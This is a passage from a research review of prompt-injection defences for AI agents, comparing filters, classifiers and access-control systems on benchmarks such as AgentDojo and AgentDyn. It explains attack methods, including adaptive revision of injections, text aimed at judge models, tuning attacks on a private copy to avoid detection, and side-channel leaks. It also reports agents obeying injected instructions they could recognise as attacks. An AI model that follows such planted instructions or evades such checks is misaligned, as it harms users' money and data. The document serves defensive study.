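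Biswas also tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. It missed 81% of the harmless-looking planted instructions, but it gave an attack a higher score than a harmless document about 91% of the time. Its threshold was wrong for documents, so resetting it on documents would recover some of the misses. Because the judge is a language model, it can also follow instructions in the attacker's text. When Biswas added text aimed at the judge, its miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same text made the attacks easier for the larger Prompt Guard 2 to detect, cutting its miss rate from 56% to 4%. This is some evidence for combining different kinds of filter, though the test used only about 210 attacks.

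### Attackers who revise their attacks

Biswas's main tests used fixed lists of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met) was near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 90% for most of them.

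Only four of the 12 were filters in the sense used here. Three others changed the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, and three retrained the model on examples of attacks. The last two were detectors that relied on a check hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs, since the user's request can't have caused it.

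| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Changed prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Changed prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Retrained model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Retrained model | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
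| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested each one on its own benchmark. RPO and Circuit Breakers, for instance, are defences against jailbreaks. The figures also reflect a very well-equipped attacker. The researchers set no realistic limit on computing power, and their automated attack on the filters could see each filter's score after every attempt, which few attackers of a commercial service would see. They also ran a competition with over 500 people, who often had much less information. On the scenarios chosen for comparison, the participants collectively broke every defence, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of the scenarios.

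Many of the successful injections got past the filters because they contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user. A filter could have caught them only by also flagging a lot of ordinary text. Better training may not fix this, and Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't either. Munirathinam reports a more hopeful result: an attack that reduced one detector's catch rate from 100% to zero still failed against the full set of detectors in all 20 cases. However, that attack exploited a weakness of one detector, and an attacker who knew about the full set would presumably have targeted all of it.

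Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their usefulness depends on how many real attacks are unsophisticated, and the pages Chen and colleagues collected suggest that many are. When the researchers replayed real injections unchanged against seven agents, they succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks.

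### A filter in front of a browser agent

Chen and colleagues then tested their own filter against both kinds of attacker. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and had 1,024 tasks on pages with injections. The filter read each page before the agent did. If the filter flagged a page, the agent was told the page was blocked and continued without it. Each attack began with the original injection, which an automated attacker could then revise for up to 64 attempts.

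| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded at the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Legitimate tasks completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The filter blocked 94.53% of the original injected pages, but it reduced the number of tasks in which an attack succeeded on the first attempt by only about two-thirds, from 41 to 14. If it had blocked effective and ineffective attacks at the same rate, only about two would have remained. Perhaps the injections that were good at steering the agent were also good at passing the filter. Blocking a page can also make an attack succeed, because some attackers only want to disrupt the task. The numbers are too small to show which mattered more.

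Most of the remaining benefit disappeared when attackers revised their attacks. The filter stopped more attacks when the attacker had eight attempts than when it had 64, so it is most useful against someone who gives up early. It also worked better against attacks that had to change something, such as by sending a message, cutting their success rate within 64 attempts from 82% to 67%. When the attacker only wanted to alter the agent's answer, the success rate with the filter in place was still 91%.

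After each failed attempt, the automated attacker learned how the agent had responded, which someone who plants text on a public web page usually can't do. But an attacker who can buy the same browser could test attacks on a private copy and publish only the version that works. The victim's logs would then contain no failed attempts that could serve as a warning. The victim might not notice the successful attack either, since the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something.

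The filter flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and almost every false alarm prevented the agent from completing a task it would otherwise have finished. In the hypothetical traffic of 100,000 pages with 100 injections, the filter would prevent two or three unrevised attacks from succeeding. It would also make about 6,600 legitimate tasks fail, if each page belonged to a separate task. A higher threshold would reduce the number of failed tasks. The filter is easier to justify for an agent that faces determined attackers, or whose mistakes do far more harm than an interrupted task.

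### The strongest results for filters

Filters have done much better at the narrower job of stopping a model from giving out dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution" for their classifiers, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. A language model then generated many training examples from that list. When a new threat appears, the researchers can edit the list and generate new examples.

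*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor to an output classifier that read answers in isolation, which left gaps that attackers could use. The new classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Classifiers that need little computing power screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. Some of the classifiers are linear probes, very simple models that read the main model's internal activity instead of its text. The system needs one-fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline, which classifies whole exchanges, and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

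Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system with a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many forbidden questions. None of their attacks drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. That is a much better result than any filter had in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, and the attacks came from people rather than a fixed list. But the measure is lenient, because an attack that extracted full answers to three of the eight questions would not count as a bypass. The company that built the system also reported the test.

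This job is easier mainly because harmful content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, is dangerous whoever asks for it, so a classifier can learn to recognise it from the text. But it often can't tell from the text of a payment request whether the request is theft, as in the landlord example from Siu and colleagues. Biswas's results fit this explanation, since the detectors that noticed harmful content did well on jailbreaks and badly on harmless-looking injections.

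Dangerous text is also easier to guard against than a hijacked agent, because the text has to appear in the output, where a classifier can look for it however the question was worded. An attacker who hijacks an agent may need only one tool call with ordinary-looking values. Few honest users ask for anything close to a nerve agent, whereas many web pages contain legitimate instructions to click, log in or fill in a form. That helps to explain why one system can refuse one request in 2,000 while the browser filter flags one clean page in 14. A company can expect a good deal of protection from an output guardrail against a well-defined kind of dangerous text, but it has much less reason to expect the same protection against unwanted payments.

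### How much the models resist by themselves

A filter adds less when the model behind it already ignores most injections, and models have improved quickly. The previous section's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are now out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a *System Card* (2026) that reports the company's tests of the model. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

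Other companies' models did worse on the same benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) lists attack success rates within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. Attacks on Luna, the family's least robust model, succeeded in 43.9% of cases. A firm that chooses a cheaper model for its agent may therefore lose more protection than a filter would restore.

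In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce that result, and stronger attackers may do better than those tested. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with outside defences switched off, resisted a team of cooperating attack agents through 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and through all 320 attempts in 66%.

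Willison (2026) accepts that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed even after 6,000 failed attempts by others.

A separate check can help even if the checker is no more capable than the agent. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify injected pages and, in separate runs, carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack when it only had to classify it. Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 16% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on under 2%. The researchers counted even partial compliance as following, so these rates are higher than the rates of successful attacks. Still, a model carrying out a task evidently misses attacks that it can recognise,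 and a second call to the same model could catch some of them.

Anthropic's own figures for added safeguards are among the best for any agent. VentureBeat reported, citing the model's system card, that attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Those rates are per attempt, and repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced attackers' success after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% on an agent that operates a graphical interface. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards.

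## Tests of limits on what an agent may read and do

Rewording an attack helps the attacker much less against access control than against a filter, because access control doesn't have to recognise the attack. Researchers have built three main kinds of limit for agents. The weakest hides tools that the task doesn't yet need. A stronger one checks the values in every tool call against written rules, and the strongest tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. Stronger limits cover more kinds of attack, but they take more work to set up and can block more legitimate tasks.

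### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from a single benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: the chat service Slack, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, calendars and files. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and a set of attacker's goals for each setting, such as sending money to the attacker's account. In each test case, the agent works on one task, and the data it reads contains an injection that tries to make it carry out one of the attacker's goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases.

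After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too. The benchmark measures the attack success rate and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers can measure utility with or without attacks.

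AgentDojo's designers warned against relying on a fixed list of attacks and made the benchmark extensible so that others could add attacks aimed at a specific defence. Narisetty and colleagues found that researchers had still tested access controls for agents mostly on fixed lists. The filters and other defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked strong because they, too, had been evaluated on fixed lists.

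### Hiding tools until the task needs them

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) propose a method called risk-aware causal gating. For each tool, a developer records what the agent must have before using it, what the tool produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also needs an authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient.

Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. A planning program chains together the tools needed to search the inbox, read the email, write a draft, and send it. The agent sees only the next tool, and the sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user had asked only for a summary, the sending tool would never appear, so the agent could not follow an instruction in the email to forward it.

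The planner selects the route with the fewest points. Each step adds one point, and each risky tool adds a penalty, which the operator can adjust, to favour safer routes. When Iyer and Suresh Babu set the penalty too low, the planner chose short routes through dangerous tools that nobody had authorised. The software kept those tools hidden, and 11% of tasks failed. With a higher penalty, the planner chose longer routes that obtained authorisation first, and every task succeeded.

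The main test used 80 tasks, each with three differently worded injections, in which a dangerous tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. A simulated agent that follows any injection it can carry out followed all of them when it was shown all the tools. It followed 25% when it was shown only the next tool needed, and none when risky tools also required authorisation. Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and three of Amazon's Nova models, showed the same drop from 25% to zero.

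That uniformity probably comes from the test's design. A quarter of the tasks contained a shortcut that revealed the dangerous tool too early. The test software also forced models to choose a tool where it could, so a cautious model may have had no way to refuse. The zero is close to true by definition, since no agent can call a tool that the software withholds. But it depends on the authorisation being genuine. When injected text could record a false authorisation, the rate returned to 25%.

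Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote all the tasks and attacks themselves and did not use AgentDojo. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler form of tool hiding on AgentDojo in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Before the agent starts, a language model picks the tools that the task needs, and the software removes the others. This cut the number of successful injections from 152 to 20.

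Hiding a tool gives no protection once the tool becomes available. After the agent has drafted its reply to Dana, it can use the sending tool, and an instruction in the email could still change the recipient. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in the simpler method, which ignores the values in a call and so must either remove a tool that the user needs or leave it open to any use.

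### Checking each call against rules

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, checks both the tool's name and the values in the call. In their example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list that arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account, "alice". One of those emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. By the time the agent reads it, Progent's policy includes this rule:

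`allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"`

The agent's call to post the summary names alice as the recipient, which meets the condition, so Progent allows it. Progent would refuse the same message to bob. The injected instruction needs a different tool, `send_email`, which Progent also refuses because no rule allows it. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The agent receives a message explaining the refusal and can continue the user's task.

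Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes the first version, using only the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. For the to-do list, that version can allow little more than a search for the email, because the rest of the work is still unknown. The model may therefore propose changes to the policy after a tool returns a result.

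A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, then checks for any call that the new policy would allow but the old one would refuse. If there is none, the change only narrows the agent's authority and takes effect at once. A change that widens it needs a person's approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, but restricting it to alice does not. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the updates widened the agent's authority, so a person would have to approve few of them.

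With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while preserving utility. On ASB, another agent benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to simulate a careless user.

Automatic approval removes the solver's protection, so the 1.0% depends on a language model rarely being fooled by the hostile text it reads. The system enforces a soft policy, although the enforcement itself is hard in Baracaldo's sense. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that hostile tool results may lead the update step to loosen the limits.

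The version in which the policy never changed after the model first wrote it is a better test of the principle, because an injection can't influence that policy. Attack success was still only 2.5%, and the remaining attacks must have used calls that the policy already allowed. Updates lowered the rate further because most of them narrowed the policy as the agent learned more.

No attack succeeded when people reviewed the first policy and every expansion of its permissions. However, the reviewers acted as security-conscious users who never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and reject malicious addresses, so the test did not account for approval fatigue.

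Shi and colleagues also left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, in which an injection steers the agent towards a different hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it without an injection. That is reasonable for hotels, but the headline figure therefore excludes attacks that succeed entirely through permitted actions, and narrow access can't prevent those attacks.

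Developers can run Progent as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent's code. The proxy can't check built-in tools whose calls bypass it, so this setup may not provide complete mediation. Protecting those tools requires adding a few lines of code to the agent.

### A second team tests Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used eight tasks from each of three settings, leaving out travel because the model got stuck in very long loops there, and ran the whole study three times. They also tried an adaptive attack aimed at the model that updates Progent's policy. The table gives averages over the three runs, with utility measured under the standard attack.

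| | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut attack success by a factor of six, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls per task. This trade-off varied by setting. In banking, Progent stopped nine in ten of the attacks that had worked without it, and did not reduce the agent's useful work. In the office setting, Progent halved the agent's useful work, although no attack had succeeded there even without a defence.

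The office result is partly due to the tasks, most of which were reading and summarising. The injections reached the small model, but it did not follow them. In banking and on Slack, the user's own task already involved sending something, and the model was more likely to add the attacker's action to it.

Shi and colleagues found little loss of utility with GPT-4o, so much of the loss here may come from a small model writing poor policies. A company that uses a cheaper model to write policies should measure how many legitimate tasks the policies block, as well as how many attacks they let through.

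The 2.6% under adaptive attack is weak evidence that Progent is robust. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise meant to persuade the policy writer also made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. They tried only one attack template on one weak model. Their work has not been peer reviewed, and their employer, LaunchSafe, builds tools of this kind. Shi and colleagues ran three other adaptive attacks and saw only slight increases, which adds some support for Progent's robustness.

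Neither team tested an attack that uses only permitted actions. Rewording can't get a message past a rule that fixes its recipient, so a capable attacker would try to reach the goal using only calls the policy allows. Narisetty and colleagues name this as their next experiment. Until someone runs it, Progent's low attack rates apply mainly to attackers who ask for something obviously outside the task.

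### Tracking where data came from

Progent's rules cover what a call contains, but not where its values came from or why the agent decided to make it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove that this missing information matters. Their proof compares two runs in which the agent receives the same request and reads an identical document, but the document's author is a manager who may approve a payment in one run and an outsider in the other. A fixed test that uses only the text and the request must give the same answer both times, so it either refuses the manager or obeys the outsider.

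The proof applies to any filter that looks only at text, however well trained. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that permissions alone can't determine which of two permitted actions the user wants. An agent therefore needs a model to interpret the request and something outside the model to track who wrote each piece of text.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, keeps track of this with two models and an interpreter. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise their recent emails on Project X and send the summary to their manager. In CaMeL, a planning model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the emails, summarises them, looks up the manager's address and sends the summary.

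The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It stores the emails in a variable that the planning model never reads. To summarize them, it calls a second model that reads the emails but has no tools. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and the people who may read it, and the summary inherits the emails' tags. A policy checks those tags before the message is sent. If the manager was not allowed to read one of the emails, the policy can stop the message or ask the user.

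An injection in one of the emails can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient, because the program was complete before either model read the emails. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Developers also have to rebuild an agent to use it.

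FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is a more flexible variant. The planning model chooses one step at a time and sees most results as they arrive. The software puts a result into a variable only if reading it would make the model's context less trustworthy. The model can read the variable later, but it then loses permission to take some actions.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter label. If the sales and finance teams may read one file, and the finance and legal teams another, only the finance team may read a summary of both. One policy blocks consequential tool calls if untrusted data influenced the decision to make them. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it. Costa and colleagues note that the second policy alone does not stop an injection from steering the agent, but it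 limits where the steered agent can send data.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES's use of variables cut that to 21, and enforcing the policies cut it to zero. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes, which Costa and colleagues discounted after checking them by hand. Some of the cases they discounted across the study were calls that the policies had blocked. In others, the policies permitted the action, or the injection changed only some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but it doesn't show that no attack did harm.

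The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without policies. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. However, that agent is easy to beat because it is allowed to do almost nothing consequential after reading one untrusted email.

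Part of that loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. CaMeL's smaller loss may also be partly due to its model, o3, so the two systems' figures don't show which design is better. These models are old by now, and a current one would probably fail fewer tasks because of such mistakes.

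### When untrusted text has to decide

Better models won't recover every lost task. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the agent can choose its steps without seeing the data's contents. It can in 95% of the office tasks, but in only 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. After it reads the file, FIDES's policies no longer let it schedule a payment. This refusal is intended, because the labels don't show whether a bill is genuine or forged, but it also prevents the agent from paying genuine bills.

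Restricting how much information can pass from the untrusted text to the planning model is a partial remedy. In the earlier example of an agent that adds meetings from email to a calendar, a second model without tools reads the email and outputs only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the email requests a meeting. The planning model receives only that word, which is too short to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details, and the software copies them into the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

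An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar but couldn't make the agent email anyone's files. For most users that is an acceptable risk. The remedy would not help with the invoices discussed earlier, where one false detail is enough to steal money. Costa and colleagues describe yes-or-no answers as part of the design but did not use them in the AgentDojo tests.

Restricting what the agent reads can also make it guess. One banking task told the agent to change the user's password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see the amounts and dates, but the software had hidden the untrusted descriptions in variables, which the agent didn't look at. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policies allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

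### Who writes the rules and labels

All these systems enforce their rules reliably, so their security depends mostly on whether the rules are right. On ASB, Progent's automatic policies let 3.9% of attacks through, while the researchers' handwritten rules stopped them all. Most failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. An organisation may have that knowledge, but a policy writer given only the request and the tool descriptions does not.

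*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes writing rules by hand as error-prone, and a rule that suits one request may be wrong for the next. An agent needs to send email when the user asks it to update a colleague, but sending email is dangerous when the user wants only a summary of the inbox. Progent lets an organisation write a few permanent rules by hand, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company, and have a model write the rest for each task. The model's rules can't override the permanent ones.

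FIDES needs few rules, but someone has to label the data. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also matched the labels to the attacks. A company labeling its own systems has no such list of attacks and will probably miss some fields.

The effect of leaving a field unlabeled depends on the system's default. Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES, as deployed, treats data with a forgotten label as trusted, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Even when labels are correct, a user can cause untrusted text to be treated as trusted by pasting it from a web page into a request, because these systems trust whatever the user enters.

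### Leaks through the agent's choices

Data tracking stops an agent from copying a secret into a message, but the agent can still reveal the secret through its actions. Suppose it reads a confidential sales figure, then opens one page of a public website if the figure is above target and another if it is below. Neither request contains the figure, but the website's owner can tell whether the company met its target.

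Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES blocks direct flows of secret data, but they state that an observer may still learn something from the order or timing of the agent's calls. To block these indirect flows as well, FIDES would essentially have to refuse every outwardly visible call after the agent has read anything secret, and the agent could then complete few useful tasks.

CaMeL has the same weakness. Besides the leak through error messages mentioned earlier, its designers demonstrated a leak in which a visible result depends on secret data without containing it. Each such leak reveals little, so stealing a customer database this way would be slow. But some valuable secrets are short, such as whether a merger will go ahead, and a single visible result could reveal one.

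### Using permissions that already exist

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose Conflux, a system that avoids much of the work of writing policies by using the organisation's existing access-control system instead of separate rules for the agent. Conflux records everyone whose data influenced an action and allows the action only if each of them has permission for it in that system.

In the Conflux example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report that Ben wrote. Both people influence the update, so Conflux allows it only if both have permission to edit the record. If Ben doesn't, an instruction in his report can't make the agent edit the record for him. This applies Willison and Bista's rule about dropping privileges and directly addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem, because Ben can't use Ava's authority.

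Conflux also allows some work that the strictest policies block. Untrusted text may supply a value or decide what the agent does next, as long as its author has permission to take the resulting action. The order of steps therefore matters. If part of Ava's task doesn't depend on Ben's report, the agent can do that part before reading the report, while only Ava's permissions apply.

The rule works better for colleagues who already have accounts than for strangers. The shop's customer has no permission to issue refunds, so Conflux would refuse any refund that the customer's ticket had influenced. The shop would have to give each customer permission to obtain refunds on their own orders. Ava might instead lend Ben permission for a single action. The design describes such delegation, but the running system does not yet support it. Conflux also inherits any mistakes in the existing permissions.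 If the company lets every employee export the customer list, an injection written by any employee can make the agent export it.

Other recent systems address narrower gaps. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt mention PACT, which records the origin of each value in a call, and CaMeLoT, which checks the order of steps in a CaMeL plan before the plan runs.

Conflux is so far better supported by proof than by experiment. The proof assumes an accurate record of everyone who influenced the model, which is another form of the same labelling problem. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many legitimate tasks Conflux would block, and in their AgentDojo runs the agent only read data. Nobody has yet published a test of whether Conflux stops harmful payments or messages while allowing legitimate ones.

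## Experiments that test both kinds of control on the same tasks

The tests described so far mostly measured one kind of control at a time. They used different models, tasks and attacks, so a filter's result in one test can't fairly be compared with a policy engine's result in another. Several studies from 2026 ran both kinds of control on the same tasks. Access controls usually let fewer attacks through than filters did once attackers could revise their attempts. But some access controls, like some filters, stopped the agent from doing its job.

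### Tasks the agent can't plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defences look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. The outside text in AgentDojo also contains few useful instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in, so a defence loses little by ignoring all instructions in that text.

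AgentDyn has 60 tasks, split between shopping, managing software projects on GitHub and daily life. Every task includes a step the agent can't foresee and at least one helpful instruction in outside text. On average, a task takes about seven steps and gives the agent 33 tools, compared with three or four steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 attack cases, all using a fixed, well-known style of injection.

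The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Changed prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Changed prompt | Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
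| Filter | Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Access control | Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Access control | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Access control | Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Access control | DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Protect AI's filter and PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also flagged helpful instructions and removed text that the agent needed. Prompt Guard 2 did not remove needed text when there was no attack. When it found an injection in the result of a tool call, it discarded the whole result, so the user's task often failed too. Over a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against Prompt Guard 2.

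The access controls lost utility for other reasons. CaMeL can't add a step after it has written its program, and every AgentDyn task needs one, so CaMeL completed none of them. An agent that did nothing would get the same perfect security score. Tool Filter, which picks the tools at the start, hid tools that the agent later needed. Progent can update its policy during a task, but it struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost everything useful.

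DRIFT did best of the four. It also starts with a plan, but a model then judges whether the agent may depart from that plan. Some of AgentDyn's designers also built DRIFT and PIGuard, but PIGuard's poor result on the test suggests that they did not design it to favour their own work.

The tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, doesn't fit in the table because it is a retrained version of another model, Llama 3.3 70B. It completed 55% of tasks and let through 9% of attacks, the best balance that Li and colleagues found. It is neither a filter nor an access control, and it had failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

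Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them all to finish without asking. This may have made the losses larger, because a real user could have approved some of the unexpected steps.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, reran AgentDyn with two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. CaMeL again completed none of the 60 tasks, and Progent completed 3 and 4, compared with 27 and 41 for the undefended agents. DRIFT completed 9 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and none with Qwen. With Qwen, 510 of the 560 attacks succeeded against Progent, but only 180 succeeded with no defence. A policy engine that can only refuse calls should not nearly triple the number of successful attacks, so the result may come from a fault in the rerun rather than a weakness in Progent.

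Security and usefulness are compatible on these tasks. Wang and colleagues used an automated search to write a defence that let through 17 of the 560 attacks, and GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of the 60 tasks with it. But the search used results on AgentDyn to improve the defence, so the defence might do worse on other tasks.

### Attacks revised against each defence

Nasr and colleagues did not try their adaptive attacks on access controls. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including four access controls, with an automated attacker. The attacker has six rounds to improve each injection and gets only a count of how many times each version succeeded. It isn't told which defence is in place or what the user will ask. These limits make it much weaker than the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' tests, and closer to someone who plants text on a public page.

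The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack and travel, with 389 attack cases.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Changed prompt | Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Changed prompt | Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
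| Filter | Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Filter | DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Access control | Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| Access control | DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Access control | CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Access control | ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The revised attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required each revised injection to be new. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

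Ma and colleagues highlight five defences that looked strong against the fixed attack: PIGuard, Protect AI, DataFilter, DRIFT and Progent. Progent was the only one of the five to hold up against the revised attack, although two other defences, CaMeL and ROPE, also did. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled but remained low, while the other three, all filters, lost much of their protection. PIGuard went from stopping every attack to missing more than a quarter. In the banking tasks, 56% of revised attacks succeeded against it, compared with 67% against an agent with no defence.

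The gap between the two kinds of control was narrower on some models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised attacks succeeded in 9.0% of cases against DRIFT and 4.6% against PIGuard. But the agent completed 67% of its tasks with DRIFT and 33% with PIGuard.

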